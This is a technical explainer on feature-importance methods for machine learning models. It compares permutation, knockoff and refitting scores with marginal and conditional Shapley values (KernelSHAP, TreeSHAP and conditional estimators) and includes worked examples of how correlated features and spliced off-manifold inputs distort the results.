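A dataset with 100 features requires training 100 more models, and *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for such scores, warns that this can be a problem when each model is slow to train. An alternative is to train a large collection of small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features. Averaging the models trained without feature j then gives f_−j with no further training. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) credits this idea to Gan and colleagues and reports that it does especially well with correlated features. But the resulting scores explain the collection, so an analyst with some other model to explain would still have to retrain that model.

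Hooker and Mentch prove that these methods, which look so different, measure nearly the same quantity in a linear regression. Let β_j be the coefficient of feature j, and let r_j be the part of the feature that a linear regression on the other features cannot predict. If the features depend on one another linearly, conditional permutation, leaving the feature out, and permuting and refitting all have an expected score of about

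β_j² × Var(r_j),

or twice that amount. Ordinary permutation gives 2β_j² × Var(x_j), with the full variance of the feature in place of the unpredictable part. The factor of two arises because a refitted model replaces r_j with its average, while conditional permutation replaces it with a fresh random draw, which adds that draw's variance to the error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) puts a factor of 1/2 in its definition of conditional permutation, which brings the two onto the same scale under squared error. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation the methods also ranked the features in the same order for forests and neural networks, apart from random variation.

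The choice of method can matter on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly rentals in a bike-sharing scheme from 14 features. Ordinary permutation and permute-and-refit ranked many features similarly, but temperature was important under ordinary permutation and quite unimportant under permute-and-refit. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest permutation scores might have chosen temperature over year, which Hooker and Mentch warn could harm later analysis. The true ranking is unknown, and the low score does not show that temperature has no effect on rentals, because the dataset also records how warm it feels, the month and the season, which can probably provide most of the same information.

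### Zero scores for redundant features

The remedies lower the scores of correlated features because r_j shrinks as the other features predict feature j better. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that x1's score on the true function under exact conditional permutation falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x2 rises from 0 to 0.9. This puts x1 below x7, which scores about 0.042 although its coefficient is half as large. Ordinary permutation instead ranks x1 too high when the model is a forest.

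When two features are identical, both scores fall to zero. The table gives the results for f and g under squared error, assuming unlimited data.

| Method | x1 and x2 in f | x1 and x2 in g | Both features removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | 0.5 and 0 | 8 and 4.5 | 0.5 for either model |
| Conditional permutation | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 for either model |
| Knockoffs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 for either model |
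| Leave out and refit | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |
| Permute and refit | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 |

Anyone who read the zeros as "unimportant" and deleted both columns could no longer predict the outcome. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the same warning about medical and policy questions, where two perfectly correlated variables would both have zero importance even if they strongly predicted who benefits from a treatment.

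The usual remedy is to remove correlated features as a group. Hooker and Mentch call this the most reliable diagnostic they know of, and *xplainfi* includes it as leave-one-group-out. It works for f and g, as the last column of the table shows. Shuffling the two columns together also keeps every query on the manifold, because each data point receives a matching pair of values. It gives f and g the same score. Replacing both features with ordinary knockoffs does not work. If x1 always equals x2, the definition forces each knockoff to be an exact copy of the original, so the replacement changes nothing. The analyst would have to build knockoffs for the pair as a unit.

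*iLOCO* (2025) uses grouped removal to find redundant pairs. It adds the two individual scores and subtracts the joint one, which for the two-feature data gives 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A strongly negative result indicates that the features matter but can replace each other, while a positive one indicates that they work in combination. A pair that does both could score near zero. If a dataset contains three copies of the same feature, removing any two doesn't make predictions worse, so a search through pairs would miss all three. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs but more than 160,000 triples, so the analyst generally needs some idea of which features belong together.

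Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, address what they call correlation bias differently. They estimate what the leave-one-out score would have been if the feature had been independent of the others. This score does not depend on the correlation, but calculating it requires the true relationship between features and outcome at combinations that hardly ever occur. This reintroduces extrapolation error, which they address by assuming that the relationship is partly linear.

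Borgonovo and colleagues prove that ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice their decorrelated score when the model predicts perfectly under squared error. So ordinary permutation importance estimates something meaningful as long as the model is also correct off the manifold, which we can't check from the data.

In a later paper, *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that when the other features predict a feature perfectly, its importance is "not identified", meaning that no amount of data could determine it. This describes the two-feature example better than an importance of zero does, because we cannot tell from the data which of the two features the outcome copies.

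### The model or the prediction task

Refitting has another drawback for explaining a particular model, because its scores depend on newly trained models. The scores measure how well a learning algorithm can do without a feature, which describes the data and the algorithm more than the model in use. Hooker and Mentch, joined by Zhou, accept this in the title of their paper's 2021 journal version, where they write that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The same problem arises when researchers use refitting to evaluate other explanations.

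Bladen and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task, and work out both for linear regressions in which all the features are equally correlated. On a square-root scale, ordinary permutation gives the coefficient times a measure of the feature's spread. Refitting gives roughly β_j(1 − Δ), where Δ runs from 0 for independent features towards 1 for identical ones. The exact refitting formula rests on a conjecture that their simulations support. The refitting measure is proportional to the t-statistic, which measures how clearly a coefficient differs from zero. Statisticians have long reported coefficients and t-statistics together without asking which is the true importance, and Bladen and colleagues also decline to choose between their two measures.

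An analyst with a practical decision to make can often choose between refitting the model and shuffling a column. A hospital that wants to know whether it can stop paying for a blood test should refit, because it would retrain its model without the test. An engineer who worries that a sensor may fail and return random readings should shuffle that sensor's column, because the failure would produce the same kind of mismatched inputs. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about the random forest literature, says that the high scores irrelevant features receive through correlation are "not outright wrong". They surprise only users who expect the scores to behave like regression coefficients. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise holds that whether importance should ignore correlation depends on what one wants it to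 capture.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, want to explain the given model, and they reject both kinds of remedy. They consider scores that are too low for correlated features just as worrying as extrapolation, and they object that refitting takes a lot of computation and depends on how the analyst trains the extra models. Their method changes a feature slightly from its actual value, records how the prediction changes, and adds up these changes along paths that stay near the data. A feature's importance is the variance of the resulting curves. In their experiments, the rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary permutation when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it extrapolated badly. The method was also much faster.

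Small steps avoid the empty corners, but the scores still depend on model behaviour that the data don't determine. Suppose x1 and x2 are continuous and almost equal. Near any real data point, a small increase in x1 alone raises f by the size of that increase and g by four times as much. The method would therefore give f and g different scores, even though their predictions on real data are almost the same. It also can't be used for features such as pregnancy status, which don't change by small amounts.

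### Testing whether a score is zero

Scientists often use importance scores to decide which features to study further, such as which of thousands of genes might affect a disease. They then need to know whether a small positive score is real or due to chance. A true conditional score of zero means, at least for an ideal model, that the feature does not improve the prediction once the others are known.

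The simplest test, used by Watson and Wright, subtracts the model's loss with the real feature from its loss with the knockoff at each data point, then applies a paired t-test to see whether the average difference is above zero. The calculation becomes difficult when the true score is close to zero, which is where a test matters most. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain why using the example of estimating the square of an average. If the average is not zero, the estimate's error follows a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but if it is zero, the error has a different distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the average is close to zero, neither description is accurate. Leave-one-out scores behave the same way under squared error, so Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the confidence intervals, which makes them valid but overcautious near zero.

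Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that conditional permutation has an advantage over refitting for features that add nothing to the prediction. Conditional permutation gives such a feature a score of zero if either the model ignores it or the replacement values come from the right conditional distribution. In the first case, replacing the values has no effect, however poor the replacements are. In the second, the altered data have the same distribution as the original data, so the average loss is unchanged even if the model uses the feature. Refitting compares two separately trained models, each with its own errors, and the score is correct only if those errors cancel. In a linear setting, the bias of conditional permutation shrinks with the square of the estimation error, while that of refitting shrinks only in proportion to it. This guarantee covers features that add nothing, and is less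 informative about how to rank those that matter.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also correct the earlier significance test for conditional permutation, which had not allowed for the unusual behaviour near zero. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) presents a test that works with any model and has guarantees for finite samples, not just in the limit of unlimited data. All such tests still need assumptions, because no test of whether a feature adds information, given the others, is valid for every distribution, as shown in a proof by Shah and Peters that Watson and Wright cite.

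*TRIP* (2025) offers a test meant to detect when extrapolation has distorted ordinary permutation scores. In its simulations, the test flagged correlated features whose ordinary scores were much higher than their conditional scores, and did not flag independent features. An analyst could therefore start with ordinary scores, which take less computation, and compute conditional scores only where the test flags a problem. A gap between the two scores does not prove extrapolation error, though. A linear regression with exactly the right coefficients makes no errors off the manifold, but its ordinary score for x1 in the ten-feature simulation would still be five times its conditional score.

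## Marginal Shapley values and the inputs they splice together

Refitting and conditional permutation give two identical features a score of zero each, because they remove one while the other remains. Shapley values instead average the results of removing features in every possible combination. In the marginal version, which widely used software computes, each combination produces its own spliced inputs, so the explanation of one prediction can depend on hundreds of thousands of them.

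### Dividing a prediction among the features

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose that n players join the team one at a time, and that each receives credit for the rise in earnings when they join. The credit depends on the order of joining, so a player's Shapley value is the average over all n! orders:

φ_i = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

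where v(S) is what the group S would earn without the others, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out player i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. To explain a prediction, the analyst treats the features as players and the model's output as the earnings.

The formula has four properties, or axioms:

- The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with no features known (efficiency).
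- Two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same value (symmetry).
- A feature that makes no difference to any set receives zero (dummy).
- If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs (additivity).

Shapley proved that no other formula has all four. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proved a similar result for explanations that add up one number per feature. One of its conditions, consistency, requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

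These proofs settle how to divide v among the features, but they leave open what v should be. Marginal replacement uses

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values by conditional replacement, then assumed independent features to make the calculation easier, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares what several methods are meant to estimate with what they do estimate, and the two differ for KernelSHAP.

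### How KernelSHAP works

A model with 30 features has about a billion feature sets, too many to evaluate one by one. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them in four steps:

1. Choose a coalition, meaning a set of features to keep.
2. Copy the kept values from the input being explained, and fill in the rest from a row of background data. Repeat this for every background row.
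3. Run the model on all these splices and average the outputs. The average is an estimate of v(S).
4. After many coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features were kept. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

In the regression, a coalition that keeps s of the n features has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values exactly. The regression is only a method of calculation and doesn't assume that the model is linear. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to match both exactly. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that in practice a large constant such as 1,000,000 can take the place of infinity.

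With ten features, a coalition that keeps one feature has a weight of 0.1, and one that keeps five has about 0.0014. KernelSHAP samples coalition sizes according to these weights, and *RelShap* (2026) says that KernelSHAP includes every coalition of a given size when the budget allows. The default budget is 2n + 2,048 coalitions, according to SHAP's documentation. For the census model's 13 features, that is 2,074 of the 8,192 possible coalitions. With 100 background rows, KernelSHAP would run the model on about 207,000 inputs to explain one person's prediction.

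Spliced inputs are most mixed when each person supplies about half the features. If five of ten features come from each person, 25 of the 45 pairs of features combine values from different people, compared with nine pairs if one person supplies only one feature.

Splicing can also break relationships among three or more features. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with two independent features, x1 and x2, and a third, x3, that its developers created by multiplying them. Almost every splice that keeps x1 and x2 but replaces x3 produces an input in which x3 is not their product. If x1 and x2 follow normal distributions centred on zero, as in their example, no two of the three features are correlated, so an analyst could not detect the problem from a table of correlations.

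### The two-model example at (1, 1)

The models f = x1 and g = 4·x1 − 3·x2 both predict 1 for the input (1, 1). The background data contain equal numbers of (0, 0) and (1, 1) rows. Two features form only four coalitions, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

| Features kept | Inputs to the model | v for f | v for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
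| x1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1 + 1)/2 = 1 | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 |
| x2 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. For g, these averages are

- x1: ½(2.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − (−1)) = 2
- x2: ½(−1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 2.5) = −1.5

The same calculation for f gives 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. Both pairs add up to 0.5, because the efficiency axiom requires the values to sum to the difference between the prediction (1) and the average prediction (0.5). The explanations differ only because of the queries at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

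For any linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Here the values are 4 × 0.5 and −3 × 0.5. The explanation of g therefore reflects its coefficients accurately, even though the data don't determine them.

### How the background data change the splices

The background data supply every replacement value, so they determine which splices the model receives. If the background contained only (1, 1) rows, every splice of (1, 1) would be (1, 1) again, and both features would score zero in both models. If a share p of the background rows are (0, 0), g's values are 4p and −3p. An analyst could therefore double g's values, from 2 and −1.5 to 4 and −3, by raising p from 0.5 to 1, without changing the model or the input.

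A careful choice of background can sometimes prevent impossible splices. For example, an analyst explaining a prediction for a pregnant woman could use a background of only women, so that no splice describes a pregnant man. The analyst is then comparing her with other women, and sex gets a Shapley value of zero because it never changes.

SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a single reference value or a k-means summary for larger ones. K-means replaces groups of similar rows with their centres. A centre is a kind of average and need not match any real row, so the background can be unrealistic even before splicing. The shapiq package draws whole background rows by default but can also shuffle each column separately.

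The number of background rows also matters. SHAP's standard way of masking tables uses at most 100 rows and takes a random subsample of any larger set. A group that makes up 1% of the data has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, which would leave the explanation with no comparison to that group. SHAP subsampled without notifying the user until version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, which added a log message reporting it (*Release notes*, 2026).

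### Splices that create outliers

The two-feature example shows that marginal Shapley values can depend on impossible inputs. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since both explanations correctly describe their formulas. Frye and colleagues therefore built a dataset with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each and gave each point a hidden value z of 0 or 1. For 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of z. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features were copies of the opposite value. An outlier might have its first five features near 0 and the other fifteen near 1.

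Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest, a method that detects outliers by how easily random splits separate them from the other points. It classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of why it flagged an outlier should give the five largest values to the first five features, which were the abnormal ones. About a quarter of the marginal explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and about two thirds failed at the highest. In one example, the seventh feature, which was normal, received a larger value than three of the five abnormal features. Conditional Shapley values had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

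The errors arise because splicing creates outliers. Suppose the explainer keeps three normal features of an outlier, all near 1, and fills in the other 17 from another data point. About half the time, that point has a z of 0. The splice then has three features near 1 and 17 near 0, so it is clearly an outlier even though the explainer kept none of the abnormal features. Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs for coalitions without the first five features. The outputs under conditional replacement matched those for ordinary points, but the outputs under marginal replacement followed a very different distribution. Normal features therefore receive some of the credit for making the point look strange, which narrows the gap between their attributions and those of the abnormal features.

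The test is strict, because one normal feature in the top five counts as a failure. It also favours conditional replacement, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data instead of having to estimate it. The forest does flag the spliced points, so the marginal values are calculated correctly, but they measure something different from what an investigator would want to know about a flagged point.

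Splicing also limits which coalitions are informative. Frye and colleagues explained a neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, and found that the marginal explanations depended mainly on coalitions that kept most of the pixels. When coalitions kept fewer pixels, the spliced images were so unlike digits that the network could not make sensible predictions. Under conditional replacement, much smaller coalitions were informative.

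### Features that seem to reduce accuracy

Analysts often average Shapley values over a dataset to describe a model as a whole. Frye and colleagues use the model's probability for the correct answer as the output, so that a feature's average value should be its share of the model's accuracy. On the abalone data, their neural network predicted with 78% accuracy whether a shellfish was older than the median age. One of the eight features had a large negative value under marginal replacement, as if the network would have been more accurate without it, but the values were positive under conditional replacement.

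This can happen with the model g. If its output is the score for the answer 1, and one minus its output is the score for the answer 0, then at both real data points the marginal values for the correct answer are 2 for x1 and −1.5 for x2. Anyone who read these as shares of accuracy would conclude that x2 lowers accuracy, even though x2 alone is enough to predict every outcome.

Splicing can distort marginal Shapley values even when the model is correct on every input. In a smaller example, Frye and colleagues used two binary features, which can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, with death as the outcome. Patients with severe disease usually received more treatment, so treatment and death were positively correlated, although at any given severity more treatment slightly reduced the risk. A decision tree learned the risk for every combination precisely,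 yet treatment still had a negative marginal value because splicing gave too much weight to rare combinations, such as patients with mild disease who received intensive treatment and died.

### TreeSHAP's two forms

TreeSHAP quickly calculates Shapley values for decision trees and for models that add up many trees, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. It has two forms, path-dependent and interventional, which can give different values for the same model.

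The path-dependent form estimates v(S) by following the input down each tree. At a split on a kept feature, the algorithm takes the branch that matches the input. At a split on a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training rows at that split that went down it. It needs no background data, because the tree already stores the training row counts.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes this form as an attempt to estimate conditional Shapley values, and Kumar and colleagues classify it as a conditional method. But the counts at a split reflect only the splits above it. If the tree splits on a missing feature first and on a kept feature lower down, the weights at the first split ignore what the kept feature implies about the missing one. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based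 models* (2021) describes this as assuming a Markov property along the path, and *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls it the path dependency problem.

We can see the error by writing g as a tree that splits on x1 and then on x2, with one leaf for each of the four possible inputs. To find v for x2 alone at (1, 1), the algorithm gives each branch of the first split a weight of one half, because half of the training rows went each way. It then follows x2 = 1 in both branches and reaches the leaf for (0, 1), where g returns −3, which true conditional replacement would never reach. The table gives the resulting Shapley values and those for a second tree that splits on x2 first.

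| Method for explaining g at (1, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 2 | −1.5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, x1 split first | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, x2 split first | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two trees return the same output for every input, possible or not, but their explanations differ, and neither matches the marginal or the conditional values. These trees are artificial, because a training algorithm would not create leaves that no data reach. Filom and colleagues give a more natural pair, with splits of nearly equal quality, for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently between the two trees on a substantial part of the data. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that when features are correlated, the path-dependent values need not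 converge to the marginal ones, even with unlimited data.

Frye and colleagues tested path-dependent TreeSHAP on survey data about drug use. All ten features were yes-or-no answers, so they could estimate the conditional values directly from matching rows. TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values rather than the conditional ones, though it gave more weight to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. They attribute these differences to the order of the splits, because trees tend to split on predictive features first and the algorithm gives more weight to early splits. Choosing the path-dependent form therefore does not avoid off-manifold inputs.

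Interventional TreeSHAP calculates marginal Shapley values that are exact with respect to the background rows it uses. It compares the input with one background row at a time. A leaf is a list of conditions, such as "age over 40 and female", and a splice reaches the leaf only if it meets all of them. When only the input or only the background row meets a condition, the splice must take that feature from the one that does. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that the leaf's contribution then follows from how many features must come from each, without listing the coalitions. This is equivalent to running the model on every splice that KernelSHAP could draw from the same background.

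The interventional form gives the same explanation for any two trees that compute the same function. But its running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, which encourages analysts to use few of them. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error of the estimates is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows, so cutting the rows from 1,000 to 100 roughly triples the typical error.

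### What the SHAP library does by default

According to SHAP's documentation, its tree explainer defaults to "auto", which uses the interventional form if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent form otherwise. Version 0.47, released in March 2025, added this option and made it the default in place of "interventional". The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, but Liu and colleagues report that the interventional form uses at most 100.

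Two analysts can thus call the same function on the same model and get different kinds of Shapley values, depending only on whether they supplied background data. According to Liu and colleagues, the explanations built into XGBoost and LightGBM, two packages for gradient-boosted trees, use the path-dependent form.

Since version 0.47, the shap library's implementation of KernelSHAP has by default selected only the top ten features for each explanation. In a model with more than ten features, a value of zero may mean that the feature was not selected, even if the model's output depends on it.

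## Conditional Shapley values and how they are estimated

Conditional Shapley values divide up a prediction with the same formula as marginal ones, but they start from a different value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

For conditional Shapley values, v is the model's average output over cases that share the kept values, so an exact calculation runs the model only on inputs that can occur. In the two-feature data, every case with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), both f = x1 and g = 4·x1 − 3·x2 therefore give v = 0.5 when no features are known and v = 1 when either or both are known. A feature raises v by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25 in both models.

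Features are seldom identical in practice. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model is f = x1 and the input is again (1, 1). The average prediction is 0, and someone who knows only that x2 = 1 should expect x1 to be 0.9. The Shapley values are then

- x1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55
- x2: ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

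Marginal replacement would give 1 and 0. The model never uses x2, but x2 gets almost half the credit because it carries most of the information in x1. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. With a correlation of 0.9, g no longer makes the same predictions as f on real data. Its conditional values are 0.85 and 0.15, still much closer to those of f than its marginal values, which are 4 and −3.

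*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives the conditional values for any linear model with normally distributed features. In one example, the model is x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, every feature has mean 0, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, the values are 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, the values become 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so x2 and x3 split their total of 5 almost equally. For a linear model, the slow part of the calculation does not depend on the input, so an analyst can do it once and then explain any number of predictions quickly.

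### What the values mean for an accurate model

Suppose that f(x) equals p(y | x), the true probability of an outcome y given all the features. Let x_R stand for the removed features. Averaging over them gives

v(S) = Σ p(x_R | x_S) · p(y | x_S, x_R) = p(y | x_S),

with an integral in place of the sum if the features are continuous. The value function is now the probability of the outcome given the kept features alone, and the model has dropped out of the formula. Frye and colleagues conclude that for an optimal model, conditional Shapley values describe how informative each feature is about the outcome.

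They checked this on the drug-use survey they had used to test TreeSHAP. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD, using the person's answers about ten other drugs. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. They then trained a new forest for each of the 1,024 sets of features and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values, which had required no retraining.

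The check compared averages over the whole dataset, so it does not show that explanations of individual predictions would agree. It also worked because the original forest was a good model. If a model returned 0.5 for everyone, its conditional values would be zero for every feature, but the refitted forests could still predict LSD use from some answers.

### A different distribution for every coalition

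The survey has enough matching rows to give the conditional values directly, which is unusual. With continuous features, a patient's only exact match in the dataset may be the patient herself. The estimate of v(S) would then be her own prediction for every coalition except the empty one, and every feature would get an equal share of the credit, regardless of how the model uses the features.

Each coalition of known features needs its own estimated conditional distribution. For example, predicting sex from age and pregnancy status differs from predicting age and sex from pregnancy status. With n features there are 2^n coalitions, but two of them need no conditional distribution, because v is the average prediction when no features are known and the prediction itself when all are known. That leaves 1,022 distributions for 10 features and more than a million for 20.

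Marginal replacement avoids this problem because it uses the same background rows for every coalition. The methods below either estimate the conditional distributions and draw replacements from them, or estimate v(S) directly by regression.

### Drawing replacements from similar cases

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, adapted KernelSHAP to use conditional replacement. They kept its method of calculating Shapley values from v(S) and changed only how it estimates v(S). One of their methods relaxes the requirement of an exact match:

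1. Measure the distance D between the input being explained and each training row, using only the kept features and allowing for their correlations.
2. Give each row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), so that close rows count most. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights, for example those that make up 90% of the total.
4. Splice the removed features of each of these rows into the input, run the model, and take the weighted average of the outputs.

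The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs training rows close to the input. With a small σ, the estimate relies on only a few rows and is noisy. A large σ brings in rows that do not resemble the input, and in the limit the method becomes ordinary KernelSHAP. Close rows are harder to find as the number of kept features grows. Aas and colleagues found that the method worked very well with up to about three kept features, but that the Gaussian methods were better with more. Their distance measure also requires numerical features.

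### Assuming a normal distribution

If all the features together follow a normal distribution, one mean vector μ and one covariance matrix Σ determine every conditional distribution. Given the kept features, the removed ones are again normal, with

- mean: μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)
- covariance: Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

where the subscripts pick out the rows and columns of the removed and kept features. In the earlier example, x1 given x2 has a mean of 0.9·x2 and a variance of 0.19. The analyst estimates μ and Σ once from the training data, then draws replacements for any coalition.

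The Gaussian assumption is wrong for skewed features such as income, and for data that fall into separate clusters. A Gaussian copula, which Borgonovo and colleagues also used for their corrected shuffle, partly solves this by preserving each feature's distribution. But it still restricts how features can depend on each other. For example, it cannot represent features that are only loosely related in general but reach their extremes together. Neither method directly handles categorical features such as occupation.

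Aas and colleagues compared the methods on a gradient-boosted tree model, using simulated data with ten skewed features for which they could calculate the true conditional values. The mean absolute error was 0.53 for the copula, 0.38 for the normal distribution and 0.31 for weighting similar rows. The lowest error, 0.20, came from weighting similar rows when up to three features were kept and assuming a normal distribution when more were kept. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both had errors of about 1.18. KernelSHAP's error mainly reflects the difference between marginal and conditional values, so it is a fault only if the analyst wants conditional values.

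The difference can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicted mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as the maximum balance over a year. They sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the values in each, because correlated features share credit and can each look unimportant. For one customer, the combined method found that one group raised the predicted risk the most, while KernelSHAP found that the same group lowered it the most. The true conditional values are unknown here, so we can't tell which method came closer to them.

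### Learning to fill in missing features

Generative models can learn the conditional distributions with fewer assumptions. A simple example is the conditional inference tree, which splits the training data on the kept features and draws replacements for the other features from the group that contains the input. It handles categorical and numerical features together, but the analyst has to grow a new tree for every coalition.

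Frye and colleagues instead train one neural network system for all coalitions. It is a variational autoencoder, which learns to summarise each data point as a few hidden variables z, with one additional part:

- The encoder q(z | x) estimates the hidden variables from a complete data point.
- The decoder p(x | z) generates a data point from the hidden variables.
- The masked encoder r(z | x_S) estimates the hidden variables from the kept features alone.

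Training hides a random set of features and adjusts the three parts to maximise

E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ r(z | x_S)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the data. The second penalises the masked encoder for disagreeing with the encoder, which has seen every feature. A further term keeps the distribution of the hidden variables smooth. To estimate v(S), the analyst gives the kept features to the masked encoder, draws hidden variables from its output, decodes them into replacement values, and averages the model's outputs.

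If the features describe a pregnant 30-year-old and sex is missing, a well-trained system should almost always fill in "female". But the decoder of Frye and colleagues draws each feature separately given the hidden variables z, so z has to capture all the relationships between features. If z leaves some uncertainty about sex and pregnancy status, the decoder can produce a pregnant man.

The system depends only on the data, so an analyst can reuse it to explain other models trained on the same data. But its training does not account for which relationships matter to the model being explained.

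### Predicting the model's output directly

An explainer needs only the average output v(S), so it can skip the replacements. Frye and colleagues train a surrogate, a second neural network g_S that receives the kept features and predicts the output of the original model. For each training example, they pick a real data point x and a random coalition S, replace the other features with a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1, and minimise the average of

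(f(x) − g_S(x_S))².

The best possible surrogate is exactly the conditional value function. For a given coalition and given kept values, the surrogate must return a single number c, although f(X) varies with the features it cannot see. The average squared error is

E[(f(X) − c)² | x_S] = Var(f(X) | x_S) + (E[f(X) | x_S] − c)².

The variance does not depend on c, and the last term is zero only when c equals E[f(X) | x_S]. Some image and text models are trained on masked inputs for the same reason.

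Unlike refitting, this method trains the surrogate to predict the model's output rather than the true label, so the values still explain the original model. The original model also runs only on real data points. The surrogate receives strange inputs full of −1s, but it was trained on such inputs. The method's disadvantage is that every new model needs a new surrogate.

A surrogate can also consist of a separate regression for each coalition, which is often more accurate but requires 2^n − 2 regressions for n features. An analyst can instead train one regression on every combination of data point and coalition. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, calculate that 1,000 data points then become 254,000 training rows with 8 features and more than 65 million with 16. Sampling the coalitions at random, as Frye and colleagues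 do, avoids this growth.

### Checking an estimate without the right answer

The true conditional values are unknown for almost all real data, but the equation above also lets an analyst compare estimators without them. The analyst hides features in held-out data points and measures the average squared difference between the model's actual output and the estimate of v(S). This score is the sum of the estimator's squared error and the variance that remains because the hidden features are unknown. That variance is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lower score is closer to the true value function.

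In the normal example with f = x1, suppose the analyst hides x1 and keeps x2. The variance of x1 given x2 is 0.19, so a perfect conditional estimator scores 0.19. Marginal replacement ignores x2, always estimates 0, and scores 1.

The lowest possible score is usually unknown, so the check can rank estimators but cannot show how good the best one is. The drug-use survey is an exception, because matching rows give the lowest possible score as 0.0436. Frye and colleagues report 0.0441 for their surrogate, 0.0536 for the autoencoder and 0.0634 for marginal replacement. The autoencoder removed about half of marginal replacement's excess error, and the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate also had the lowest score on their other three datasets and needed about a tenth as many model runs to reach the same precision.

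The score measures errors in v(S), some of which can cancel when the Shapley formula subtracts one value of v from another. But in simulations, Olsen and colleagues found that the methods ranked very similarly by this score and by the error in their Shapley values.

### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues found that, on simulated data, methods that assumed the correct distribution were usually the most accurate. When they replaced the normally distributed data with skewed data, the method that assumed a normal distribution lost this advantage. With only 100 training points, marginal replacement did better relative to the other methods, because there was too little data to learn how the features were related.

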